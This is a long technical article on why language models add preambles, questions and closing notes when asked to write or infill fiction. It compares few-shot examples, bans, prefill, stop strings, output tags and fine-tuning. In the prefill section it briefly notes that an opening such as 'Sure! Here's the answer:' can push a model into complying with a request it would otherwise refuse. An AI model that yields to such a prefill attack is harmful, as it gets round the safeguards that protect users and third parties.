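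These results suggest that the model does more than simple copying, but they don't establish that it performs Bayesian inference. A function vector could represent an inferred task, or it could reflect a learned pattern that only resembles inference. The tasks in these experiments have very short answers, and a vector for "continue this story without comment" may be harder to find.

### Good format, unrelated content

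Would the examples in the Wordcraft infilling prompt still suppress meta text if we shuffled their answers? The elderly man, for instance, would then recognize the young man as "he was holding a bright red box made of pine".

Both accounts predict that shuffled examples would still reduce meta text. Under the evidence account, a misplaced piece of story is improbable in any document, but more probable in one that supplies story text than in one that discusses it. The shuffled examples would also suggest that any phrase will do, so the infills might fit badly. Under the copying account, the answers keep their shape and position, so the model can still copy the pattern.

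The accounts make different predictions when the examples have good answers but each uses a different layout. The evidence account still predicts less meta text, because every example shows an input followed by the requested words. Literal copying predicts a much weaker effect, because no fixed string comes before the answers. Nobody seems to have tried either test on stories, but related results exist for other tasks.

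Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models sixteen examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the correct answers with random ones from the same set lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. But a model trained specifically to learn from examples kept 95 percent of its improvement on classification even when the examples paired unrelated sentences with random answers. Listing only the inputs or only the answers, which destroys the format, worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse.

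The method behind these results can't detect meta text, even though the results look like strong support for the importance of format. Min and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers and took the best one, so a model could not produce a comment such as "What's this for?"

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*. They let four chat or instruction-trained models write freely on nine classification datasets and checked whether each output contained an allowed answer in a recognizable form. With five examples, nearly all outputs did. Most of the gain in accuracy came from this, and little from better judgement about the right answer. Wrong answers in the examples made the models less accurate but barely affected the format of their outputs.

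The result suggests that content and format can vary independently in chat models, though an output in the wrong form isn't necessarily meta text, and choosing between two labels is very different from writing a scene. The rewriting study by Reif and colleagues suggests the same for stories, since examples of other rewrites were enough to remove nearly all invalid responses.

The Wordcraft prompt has a small mistake of this kind. In its first example, the answer describes a bright red box, but the next sentence of the story calls it a plain pine box. The printed infills were still fine.

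### Building an infilling prompt

The easiest place to start is the end of the prompt, with the story that needs filling. It should have a clear mark for the gap, a label before it, and another label where the answer will go. The examples then go above it in exactly the same layout. With two examples, a prompt for a base model could look like this:

```
Story: The baker unlocked the shop and found ____. She swept up
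the feathers before anyone came.
Missing words: a goose asleep in the window
=====
Story: "You promised," said Ines. Her brother ____, and for a while
they listened to the rain.
Missing words: turned his chair to the wall
=====
Story: The old man had rested beside the track for an hour when
____. He had never seen anything so lovely.
Missing words:
```

**Separators.** The row of equals signs shows the model where an answer ends and gives the software a place to cut. A base model that has learned the pattern will write an answer, then a row of equals signs, and then quite possibly a new story with its own gap. The software keeps only the text before the row.

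A good separator won't occur in the stories. Three asterisks would be a poor choice because they often mark a change of scene, and so would a blank line, which could be an ordinary paragraph break. Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the separator is about equally likely under every concept. A line such as "Comments" would badly violate this assumption, since readers' remarks follow it on many web pages.

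*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that every example should have an identical layout, because the model imitates the pattern. The Wordcraft prompt is slightly inconsistent, marking the gap with a line of underscores in one example and the word "[BLANK]" in the next.

**Number of examples.** The same guide reports that performance usually improves up to four to eight examples, then levels off, with little gain beyond about twenty. Min and colleagues also found little improvement after eight. Six is a sensible number to try, but these figures come from tasks with a right answer, so it's worth sampling some outputs with two examples before writing four more.

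**Length.** Both answers above have six words, so a model could learn that every answer should. If the writer wants to leave the length open, the examples should vary in length. If the gap needs a whole paragraph, examples with short phrases are misleading, whatever the instruction says. The theory of Xie and colleagues implies that longer examples work better, but the artificial examples they tested had at most ten tokens, and long examples have caused problems in practice.

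**Variety.** Anything that stays the same in all the examples may become part of the task, so the names, settings, genres and sentence structures should change, while the labels and separators should stay the same. The two examples that Coenen and colleagues print in full both begin with an elderly man sitting alone on a dark path. Their test story opens the same way, so it's hard to know how well the prompt would work for an office comedy.

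Few-shot examples can fail when they are too uniform. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) found that sixteen examples often taught small models to answer questions about compass directions with a single lower-case word, as required. But when all sixteen used one sentence template, a model learned a shortcut that gave wrong answers for the other templates, and accuracy fell from 7.35 to 3.75 percent. In a story tool, the same problem might arise if six examples all had the gap at the end of a sentence but the story had a gap at the beginning.

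Too little variety in the examples can even make the model follow the format less often. When Long and colleagues chose examples that all had the same answer, fewer outputs had an acceptable form than when the examples had different answers.

**Order.** The guide recommends putting the hardest or most representative examples last, since order can matter. For the prompt above, that would be an example where the gap contains a whole event, like the one the old man is about to witness.

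For a chat model, the same material can go into the chat template as past exchanges. Each user turn contains a story with a gap, and each model turn contains only the missing words. The last user turn contains the writer's own story, and the template then opens the model's turn. The template's markers replace the separators, and the end-of-turn marker shows where the answer stops.

This layout makes the examples more relevant to preambles because the model sees six earlier replies from the assistant, none of which starts with "Certainly!" If a user instead pasted all the examples into a single message, the model's answer would be its first reply in the conversation. The examples would then show how a text looks but not how the assistant answers, so the model might write "The missing words are:" before completing the pattern correctly. This is a reason to prefer separate turns, though there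 seems to be no published comparison of the two layouts for fiction.

A prompt that works in one model may need changes for another. Dang, Mecke and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Prompt?* that it isn't clear how well prompts carry over. They also worry that writing prompts will feel much like programming if the prompts have to follow strict hidden rules.

### Story Centaur

*Story Centaur* (Swanson, Mathewson and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface that lets people without technical training build few-shot prompts for their own writing tools. It came from another group at Google and DeepMind, a few months before the Wordcraft paper.

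The writer enters at least two pairs of inputs and outputs, then chooses the fixed strings that go before, between and after them, which the paper calls sentinels. In its introductory example the sentinels are "I saw a", "! It goes " and ". –NEXT–", so the pair "cow" and "moo" would become "I saw a cow! It goes moo. –NEXT–". The interface shows the assembled prompt as the writer types. The writer can press a button to generate more pairs with the language model, then delete the bad ones. After a few rounds there are ten or more good examples. A test mode then applies the prompt to new inputs and shows how often the output follows the format.

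A model may not follow the sentinel format, so Story Centaur generates several outputs at once and rejects any whose answer it can't extract using the sentinels. Swanson and colleagues found this sufficient when the model was capable and suited to the task.

One of their tools, Magic Word, continues a story using a word that the writer supplies. The program rejects any output that breaks the format or lacks the word, and shows the writer up to three sentences that pass. Language models are trained to continue text, and the added requirement is small. Yet even after much revision of the prompt, the tool's developers found the share of acceptable outputs "surprisingly low". They don't give a figure or report how many outputs failed for each reason. A good continuation still fails if it lacks the magic word, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that meta text was common.

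Long passages were a more general problem. When an input or output was much longer than a few sentences, it was hard to build a working prompt, and often no output passed the format check. The authors speculate that the model has more difficulty picking up the sentinels in this case. That seems plausible, because these fixed strings then make up only a small part of the prompt. The problem is also a reason not to apply the theory of Xie and colleagues too directly, since their proof assumes a perfect predictor and examples of equal length.

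Another tool, Story Spine, builds a story in smaller pieces. One prompt takes a plain plot point and produces the next, and a second rewrites each plot point in richer language to suit the story so far. This paraphrasing was surprisingly easy, but the team failed to build a prompt that completes a rhyming couplet. Examples can show the model that the second line should rhyme, but they can't give it an ability it lacks.

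### What rejection can and can't remove

Rejecting outputs takes more computation when fewer of them pass. If one output in ten passes, a tool must generate thirty on average to offer three suggestions. Generating them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

A format check also lets through any meta text that happens to have the right format. In an invented example, 30 of 100 outputs are meta text and 70 are story. If 3 of the meta text outputs and 42 of the story outputs use the separators correctly, the program accepts 45 outputs, of which about 7 percent are meta text. That is much better than 30 percent, but the program also rejects 28 usable pieces of story.

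The reduction depends on meta text breaking the format more often than story text does. This is likely for a preamble, which pushes the answer out of its expected place. It's less certain for a question such as "What's the conflict?", which a model could write between two separators. The check may also favour short outputs, since a long one has more chances to break the format before the closing separator.

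If a chat model puts its answers in braces, as in the later Wordcraft prompts, a program can keep the text inside the braces and delete any preamble outside them. It then has to discard only the outputs without a usable answer.

### What examples cost

Few-shot examples influence tone as well as format. Story Centaur includes prompts that suggest characters and situations for improvised theatre, and the suggestions matched the tone of the examples. Swanson and colleagues welcomed this because it made the tool easy to adapt for children or adults, but it could be a nuisance for a novelist with an established voice.

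Long and colleagues tested whether models copy the style of few-shot examples when writing short stories and summaries. They rewrote the sample answers in the active voice, the passive voice or a more formal style, without asking the models to change theirs. ChatGPT's score for similarity to human-written stories was 4.92 without examples, 7.73 with the original examples and 6.93 with the formal ones. Most other scores also fell when the examples were rewritten, which suggests that the models adopted the altered styles. The effect wasn't uniform, as one GPT-3.5 model did better with active-voice examples on one story dataset. The scores count shared words and phrases, so they can't separate a change of style from other changes.

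Copied content is easier to notice, such as the character named Sarah whom Wordcraft suggested to all the professional writers. If a tool uses the same six examples for thousands of people, it may push all their stories a little in the same direction. Drawing the examples at random from a larger pool would spread the influence but not remove it.

Another remedy, when the examples all share an unwanted feature, is to vary that feature and label it in each example. A Story Centaur tool called Say It Again rewrites a plain sentence in the voice of a character. In one version, each example names a different character, so the prompt shows that the style depends on the name. With five examples, none of them in the voice of the android Data from *Star Trek*, the tool could still imitate him. An infilling prompt could similarly state a genre or mood before each story.

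Examples also take up space. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, give the length of a prompt as roughly

L(instruction) + L(new input) + k × L(example)

where k is the number of examples. Each example in the infilling prompt above has about 35 tokens, so six of them add little more than 200. Six examples of continuing a 1,500-token passage would add over 9,000. That is far more than the LaMDA version of Wordcraft could handle. Current models have room for it, but the software has to send the examples with every request, and whoever pays for the model usually pays for those tokens too. (Training a model on the examples avoids this.)

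### Do current models still need examples?

A detailed instruction can sometimes replace examples. In the 2024 experiments by Long and colleagues, telling the models which answers to choose from worked about as well as showing examples, except with Llama 2. ChatGPT and the other OpenAI model used an acceptable format every time with the instruction alone, so examples could not improve their formatting. In the 2026 study of rewritten abstracts, most chat models also produced no detectable preambles when given an instruction without examples.

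*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-trained models on simple tasks that varied the format of the answer labels. Adding three examples improved the results of 15 models, but the overall gain was not statistically significant.

Dwivedi and Soni asked five chat models to sort 200 news items into four categories and to reply with only the category name. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 without examples and 0.865 with one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They conclude that the model could already recognize the categories but needed an example to show it the format. With eight examples, its score fell back to 0.553. They attribute the drop to the longer prompt, though eight short news items fill only a tiny part of this model's context window. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini had no format problems with or without examples.

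Their most striking result is that, for Llama 3.3 70B, the share of outputs their original program couldn't interpret grew from 19.5 percent without examples to 76 percent with five. They attribute this to the model writing longer justifications when given examples. If so, examples can increase meta text in a capable chat model.

But the published details don't support that explanation. The program printed in the paper searches for a category name anywhere in the output, so it should have found "World" in the sentence the paper quotes as a typical failure. Outputs were also limited to 20 tokens, which would have cut that sentence off before it reached the category. Many of these outputs did fail, but wordiness may not have been the cause.

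The best controlled comparison was made on models that accept sound as well as text. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models tasks such as transcribing speech or identifying a speaker's emotion, and asked for the answer in a set format, such as capital letters only. They measured how often the output had the right format when the prompt contained a written rule, examples, or both. The table gives their results for two of the models, one of which they tested with and without a reasoning stage before the answer.

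| Model | Rule only | Rule and one example | One example, no rule | Several examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% | 78.8% |

For Phi-4, a single example worked better than the written rule. Gemini followed the rule well but was clearly worse at inferring it from examples, even with several. Every model did best with the rule and examples together. With only the written rule and no reasoning, Gemini failed about 8 percent of the time. Adding reasoning cut that to about 1 percent, and so did adding one example without reasoning.

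A rule requiring capital letters is more arbitrary than a rule against comments, so models might infer the rule against comments more easily from examples. Still, the comparison is a reason not to rely on examples alone, especially with a model that follows instructions well.

Examples still help newer models in other ways. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a puzzle about the positions of fruit names in a network. The prompt told the models to reply with one of the allowed words and "no explanation". With 32 examples, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 percent of the answers right, and the models generally improved with more examples. Here the examples helped the models solve the puzzle, while the instruction controlled the format.

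## Instructions, wrappers and supplied opening words

A writer can also discourage meta text without worked examples, for example by using a wrapper or banning commentary outright. Prefill supplies the first words of the model's reply. A stop string is a sequence of characters that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. With output tags, the model marks where the wanted text begins and ends, and software discards the rest.

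The table shows what each remedy should do, judging by how it works. Nobody seems to have measured all five on the same stories.

| Remedy | Meta text it can stop | Meta text it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Questions about what the text is or what the writer wants | Preambles, closing notes |
| Ban | Any form it covers, if the model obeys | Forms it doesn't cover |
| Prefill | Preambles, and questions or verdicts at the start | Closing notes, notes in mid-story |
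| Stop string | Closing notes and reader comments after the string | Everything before the string |
| Output tags | Preambles and notes outside the tags | Questions sent instead of a story, and anything inside the tags |

### Wrappers

A wrapper supplies some of the information a model would otherwise be likely to ask for. The Wordcraft prompt, for example, introduces the text with "Here is my story so far", which leaves little reason for a reply asking what the next sentence is. Wrappers are less effective at preventing preambles, because "Certainly!" is a natural reply to a clear request.

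Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, suggests using XML tags (labels in angle brackets), which can separate the story from the instructions so that the model doesn't confuse them. The guide also recommends putting inputs of 20,000 tokens or more above the request, which fits the AI Brown project's finding that a request worked better after the passage.

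The guide also advises giving the reason for a rule. In its example, the prompt explains that a speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. The prompt for a story tool could similarly explain that software will insert the reply straight into the manuscript. That gives the model a reason to leave out a preamble and a closing offer of help, even if the prompt doesn't mention either.

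### A ban on commentary

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a ban when studying how post-training changes fiction. They took 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and cut each off at four points between 40 and 90 percent of the way through. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model then wrote five continuations from each point. One was the base model, and the others were the chat versions after each of three stages of post-training.

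The system message for the chat versions told them to "Write only story text" and ruled out commentary, discussion of the text, preambles and quotation marks around the continuation. The user's message asked for an ending of a given length and told the model not to summarize or describe events. The story came last, under the label "STORY SO FAR". The base model received only the story.

This ban is thorough. It explicitly excludes preambles, and its rule against commentary covers verdicts and closing notes. Its rule against summaries covers a synopsis in place of a scene. Questions to the writer aren't listed, but "only story text" excludes them too.

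Li and colleagues found that post-training made the continuations more uniform, with more evenly sized shifts of topic, more emotionally neutral sentences and, for *New Yorker* stories, less variety of style. The continuations differed most from human writing for *New Yorker* stories, and the final model's continuations were very similar across the story collections.

They don't report checking whether the ban worked. They don't describe searching for leftover meta text or removing it, and they set no stop string that might have cut off a closing note. The five excerpts they print from the final chat version are all story text, but they chose these to illustrate rhythm and emotion. Outsiders can't check most of the stories for meta text, because the researchers don't release continuations of copyrighted fiction.

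A little leftover meta text would hardly have changed the results for the chat versions. The final version's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 43 sentences, so one neutral closing note in each would raise the share of neutral sentences by little more than one percentage point, and the gap between the model and human writers was about 16 points.

The base model's output is more doubtful. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human text. The cause could be run-on prose, since the sampling temperature was high (1.2), or it could be lists, page headings or other text without normal punctuation.

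### Training and prompt format together

As in other comparisons of base and chat models, the two models differed in their prompts as well as their training. The base model's prompt had no instruction, target length or chat template.

To estimate the effect of the prompt, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text, still without a template, as a control. On *New Yorker* stories, the variation in style between continuations fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The first chat version scored 0.52, so the instruction alone produced more than nine-tenths of the drop between the base model and that chat version. One possible reason is that the base model strayed into many kinds of text besides fiction when given only a story, but the study doesn't test this.

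The prompt mattered much less for the other results. In the two smaller collections, the instruction barely changed the variation in style. It didn't make topic shifts more even in any of the three collections, so the evenness of the later versions must have another cause. Comparisons between the three chat versions are also cleaner because all three received the same prompt.

Every chat prompt in the study included the ban, so these results don't measure its effect. To measure it, the researchers would have had to give a chat version the same request without the ban and count the meta text in both sets of outputs.

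### Can a ban prompt what it forbids?

An instruction not to write something usually has to name it, and naming it can make a model more likely to write it. The available tests of this effect concern single words.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, wrote 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer each, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. A small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each prompt with and without the instruction not to use that word. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word without a ban. Across 40,000 answers with the ban, the chance of a violation roughly followed this curve:

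P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The formula gives about 5 percent when P₀ is 0, 17 percent when it is 0.5 and 45 percent when it is 1. So a ban is least reliable when the model strongly tends to do the forbidden thing.

Rana checked whether the ban backfired by comparing the word's probability before and after adding the ban. The ban raised that probability in 27 percent of the prompts where the model's most likely answer still contained the word, and in 13 percent of the others. So naming a word can make it more likely, but most failures happened because the ban lowered the probability too little.

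The results for unlikely words may be the most relevant to current chat models, which seem to write few preambles when told to output only the text. P₀ was below 0.2 for 1,004 prompts. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 cases where it succeeded, and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. Across all 1,004, the average probability rose very slightly. If the same held for preambles, a ban would do little for a model that rarely writes them.

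There are good reasons to doubt that Rana's result applies to bans on preambles. Rana's model had to replace the obvious answer with another, while a model told to leave out a preamble can just start the story. Rana's instruction also contained the exact word to avoid. A ban on "commentary" doesn't contain any commentary, though a ban on opening with "Here is" does contain the start of a preamble.

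Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the forbidden word became more likely right after the instruction in most of the models, with GPT-OSS-20B an exception. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so the increase may come from the recent mention of the word rather than the ban. The matched prompts without the ban didn't name the word, so comparing against them doesn't separate the two effects either. Several of the models were also base models, which aren't specifically trained to obey instructions.

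In one guide, Anthropic advises users to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" to avoid bullet points and other formatting. But for preambles, the same guide recommends an instruction that includes "Do not start with phrases like 'Here is...'". It gives no test results for either piece of advice. No published experiment seems to have compared how much meta text "write only story text" and "no commentary" produce. For now, the positive wording seems safer, mainly because it also covers forms of meta text that the writer forgot to list.

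### Supplied opening words

With prefill, software adds some opening words after the marker for the model's turn, where a preamble would begin, and the model continues from there. If the words are "The old man lifted his stick and", the model appears to have already written them, so it is very unlikely to go on with "Certainly! Here is a continuation" and will almost certainly write about the old man. The human-written openings that Peeperkorn and colleagues gave their base models worked in much the same way.

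The supplied words don't have to be part of the story. Anthropic's guide mentions "Here is the requested summary:" as a prefill that people added to skip introductory text. With the preamble already in place, the model can move on to the summary. The advantage for fiction is that the tool doesn't choose how the story continues. If a tool instead starts all ten of its suggestions with "The old man lifted his stick and", the writer has less to choose from.

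*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well prefill works on exam questions. The researchers wanted open chat models to reply with a letter such as "A" or "B", so they began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the table shows how often the most probable next token was one of the allowed letters.

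| Model | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Prefill helped all four models, but two of them still often gave a higher probability to something other than a letter. On a test of social reasoning, Mistral Nemo did slightly worse with prefill (53.9 percent, down from 56.5). The supplied words make a preamble unlikely, but they don't guarantee that the wanted text comes next. An invalid token could be a formatting mark before the letter rather than the start of a preamble.

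The researchers also tried adding "Please answer only with" and a list of the options to the prompt. Prefill usually led to more correct answers than this instruction. However, that comparison used only the probabilities of the allowed letters and left out any other text the model might have written, so it doesn't show which method is better at preventing preambles.

Prefill has little effect on whether the model adds a note after the story, because by then the opening words may be a thousand tokens back. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's replies start with a preamble and 10 percent end with a note, independently of each other (invented figures). Then 28 percent contain at least one. A prefill that prevented every preamble would cut this to the 10 percent that end with a note.

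An example in Anthropic's earlier guide to prefill shows both problems. When asked to extract product details in JSON, a data format that starts with a brace, Claude announces the data, gives it, then repeats the details as a list and offers to make changes. In the version with prefill, the user supplies the opening brace, and Claude's reply contains neither the announcement nor the closing text. Unlike a JSON object, however, a story has no unmistakable end, so the model can always add another paragraph, or stop and ask whether the writer liked it.

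### The end of prefill on newer Claude models

Anthropic recommended prefill for years. The earlier guide lists skipping preambles as one use of prefill, and Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* says this trick "bypasses Claude's friendly preamble".

That advice no longer works for newer models. According to the current guide, Anthropic ended support for prefill in the final model turn with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, and requests that use it now return an error. Earlier models still accept it. Few-shot examples written as past exchanges are unaffected, because users can still place model turns elsewhere in a conversation.

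Anthropic says most uses of prefill are now unnecessary because models have become capable enough and good enough at following instructions. Prefill has also been used as an attack. Cappelletti and colleagues note that an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" can lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The guide doesn't give this as a reason for the change.

To skip preambles without prefill, the guide recommends putting "Respond directly without preamble" in the system message, along with the ban on phrases like "Here is". Users can instead ask for the output inside XML tags, or use features that return it in a fixed data structure. The guide adds that software can remove an occasional preamble that gets through, so Anthropic evidently doesn't expect the instruction to work every time.

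The change matters more for continuing a text than for skipping a preamble. With prefill, a tool could put a writer's whole draft in the model's turn, and the model would carry on as if it had written the draft itself. To resume an interrupted reply, Anthropic now suggests quoting the end of it in the user's message and asking Claude to continue from there. The model is then answering a message about the text, which is the situation that leads to preambles.

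Other developers still offer prefill. DeepSeek's API reference, *Chat Completions API*, describes a test feature that forces a reply to start with supplied text. Users can also supply reasoning for the model to continue from, whereas Anthropic's earlier guide ruled out prefill whenever Claude reasoned before replying. People who run an open model themselves can use prefill without a developer's permission, because they control the text that goes into the template.

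### Stop strings

A stop string is a chosen piece of text that ends generation when it appears in the output. Software watches for it as the model writes. According to an OpenAI help page, users can specify up to four stop strings, and the returned text leaves out the string itself. In the page's example, the model is about to write "Hello world" and the stop string is "world", so the user receives only "Hello".

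An example in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of DeepSeek's guide, combines a stop string with prefill. The prefill starts the reply by opening a block of Python code, and the stop string ends it at the mark that closes the block. The guide says the stop string is meant to prevent additional explanations.

Stories have no standard closing mark, so a tool has to find or create one. The stop string "The End" might be enough for a base model that writes reviews after its stories, as GPT-3 did in the 2020 blog post, but it has no effect on the many stories that don't end with those words. A phrase from a typical closing note, such as "Would you like", is riskier because generation would end as soon as a character offered someone tea.

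Limiting the output's length is a cruder alternative. Li and colleagues allowed about 1.5 tokens per requested word, or roughly 1,300 tokens for an 875-word continuation. At their estimate of 1.3 tokens per word, the story would use about 1,140, which leaves plenty of room for a closing note. A tighter limit would leave less room but cut off more stories mid-sentence.

### Output tags

Output tags work like the braces in the later Wordcraft prompts. A user might ask the model to put the continuation between `<story>` and `</story>`, and a program then discards everything outside the tags, including any preamble or closing offer of help.

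Tags work well with the other methods. On a model that accepts prefill, software can supply the opening tag and use the closing tag as a stop string. The first new token is then probably part of the story, and generation ends when the model closes the tag. The software doesn't have to supply the story's first words or guess its last ones. On newer Claude models, the prompt has to include an instruction to write both tags, and the program has to look for them in the reply.

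The program also needs a rule for replies with missing tags. If the model replies with a question instead of the scene, there may be no tags at all, and the program can try again or show the question to the writer. If the reply reaches its length limit, it may have an opening tag but no closing one. In that case, it makes more sense to keep everything after the opening tag than to discard a usable piece of story.

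Tags can't remove meta text that the model puts inside them. A synopsis or a mid-scene comment between the tags would go straight into the manuscript. Software that forces the reply into a fixed data structure with a "story" field has the same limitation. It can guarantee that the field contains text, but that text could still begin with "Here is the next part of your story."

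## Training a model to write the text itself

Examples, bans and output tags have to be included in every request. Fine-tuning should make commentary less likely even when someone sends a story without them, provided the model is trained to predict only story text.

Suppose that a share a of the training targets are comments, and that the model gives comments a probability of p. The average training loss from this choice is:

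L(p) = −a × ln(p) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals a. If no target is a comment, a is 0 and training keeps pushing p towards 0. The push on the model's raw scores is proportional to p, so it is twenty times as strong for a model that comments 20 percent of the time as for one that comments 1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning should therefore reduce commenting quickly while it is common and more slowly once it is rare. It works most reliably on prompts that resemble the training inputs, so a model trained on one layout may still comment when given another.

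### One training pair

Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for a Single Model that can Both Generate Continuations*, made training pairs by cutting words out of ordinary documents. One input starts with "fill:", followed by a story about a person who loves avocados, eats a sandwich covered in them, talks to a doctor and discovers an allergy. A blank marked with the number 8 comes between the sandwich and the doctor, and the target is the missing text, "After I ate it, my mouth was itchy and tingly."

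The 8 is roughly the number of words the model should write. The target has ten words, which the program rounds to the nearest of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Some inputs also end with words that the target must contain, such as "mouth was itchy". In half the pairs the blank comes at the end, so the model fills it by continuing the text.

To score the pair, the program looks up the probability that the model gives to "After" following the input, then to "I" following "After", and so on. With a mask m that is 0 for every token of the input and 1 for every token of the target, the loss is:

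loss = −(1 / Σ mᵢ) × Σ mᵢ × ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Because of the mask, the model learns to write the missing sentence, not the request. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) used a loss of this kind to train a story writer in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, and they also included the marker that ends the output in the loss. A model that has learned to produce this marker straight after the last sentence of the requested passage is unlikely to add a closing note such as "Would you like me to continue?"

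### Notes left in the targets

Fine-tuning can also teach meta text. By the formula above, if 5 percent of the targets that finish a story end with "Thanks for reading!", training pushes the model to add such a note 5 percent of the time when it finishes a story.

Li and colleagues cleaned their stories before training. They had GPT-5.4-mini pick out texts that weren't narratives, such as essays and instructions, and dropped 190 of them. From the 1,733 stories they kept, they deleted repeated titles, bylines, captions, footnotes, editorial matter and morals labelled as such. The deletions came to only 0.49 percent of the words but affected 160 stories, or about 9 percent. A collection can therefore look almost perfectly clean by word count and still have foreign text in one story out of eleven. (Most of these stories came from a collection of moral tales. Amateur fiction from a web forum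 would contain other kinds of notes, probably more of them.)

Ippolito and colleagues trained on C4, a general web corpus, so some of their targets were presumably comments. Infilling makes this less likely when the blank falls in the middle of a scene, because missing words with story on both sides are nearly always story too. If the blank is at the end, the next words on the page may be a reader's comment.

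### The 2022 infilling comparison

The Wordcraft team had said that fine-tuned models, even much smaller ones, tended to infill better than prompted ones. The 2022 study, which shares several authors with the Wordcraft paper, tested this with two Google models.

The small model was a version of T5 with 800 million parameters. T5 was originally trained to restore random stretches missing from a text, which resembles infilling. One part of T5 reads the whole input, including the words after the gap, before another part writes. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 6.4 million pairs like the one about avocados.

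The large model had 137 billion parameters, about 170 times as many, and had learned only to continue text. It received three worked examples of infilling, each with a requested length. The examples came from four sources: web pages, Reddit stories, a set of five-sentence stories called ROC Stories, and seven examples that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers made five random prompts from each source. The model could handle only 512 tokens, so the examples from existing texts had to be short.

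The main measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers put each infill into its gap and used the large model to compute the perplexity of the resulting text. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, as measured by that model.

| Text in the gap | Web text | Reddit stories | ROC Stories |
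|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with examples | 14.14 | 19.48 | 18.21 |
| T5 before fine-tuning | 10.38 | 14.08 | 22.62 |
| T5 after fine-tuning | 10.33 | 14.08 | 20.47 |
| The original words | 9.41 | 12.99 | 16.90 |

T5 did much better on web text and Reddit stories, but the large model did better on ROC Stories, whose language Ippolito and colleagues describe as simplistic and predictable.

The comparison favored the large model in one respect, since its row gives the result for the best source of examples in each column. The choice of source made a large difference. On Reddit stories, perplexity was 19.48 with examples from ROC Stories and 32.33 with examples from Reddit stories themselves. The researchers say they can't rule out that a better prompt exists, but that finding one takes a lot of trial and error.

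Three human raters also judged each of 70 cases from the Reddit stories, half infills and half continuations, on a five-point scale for how well the new text fitted its surroundings. For infilling, they rated T5 about the same before and after fine-tuning. The large model did somewhat better when it continued from the words before the gap than when it was given worked examples and the text on both sides. For continuation, the large model scored highest and the fine-tuned T5 slightly lower. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26).

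Fine-tuning contributed little to these results, although they often look like evidence that it works better than examples. Fine-tuning lowered T5's perplexity by 0.05 on web text and not at all on Reddit stories. T5's advantage on those texts came mainly from its original gap-filling training.

The large model also scored all the continuations, including its own, which Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge could bias the measure. The bias would presumably favour the large model's own writing, and its continuations of web text scored 9.34, slightly better than the 9.41 for the text people wrote. So the bias can't easily explain why T5 scored better on two of the datasets, though it might have helped the large model on the third.

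The study is only indirect evidence about meta text, because neither perplexity nor the ratings measure it separately. A question to the writer in the middle of a scene would raise the perplexity, but so would a clumsy sentence. Meta text might be one reason the worked examples did worse than plain continuation, but the paper doesn't report what was wrong with the poor infills.

Fine-tuning did improve control. Before fine-tuning, T5 tended to write infills that were too short, and users could not ask it for longer ones. Afterward, its infills for Reddit stories fell in the requested length range 88 percent of the time and used the required words about 80 percent of the time. In the Wordcraft demonstration, none of the printed infills written with few-shot examples had the requested number of words.

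### Human-written books as targets

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole books in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They argue that chat training hinders fiction writing because it rewards models for explaining things, resolving uncertainty and being honest, whereas novels need secrets and characters who lie. They therefore trained a base model, Ministral 3 14B, on about 6,000 public-domain books.

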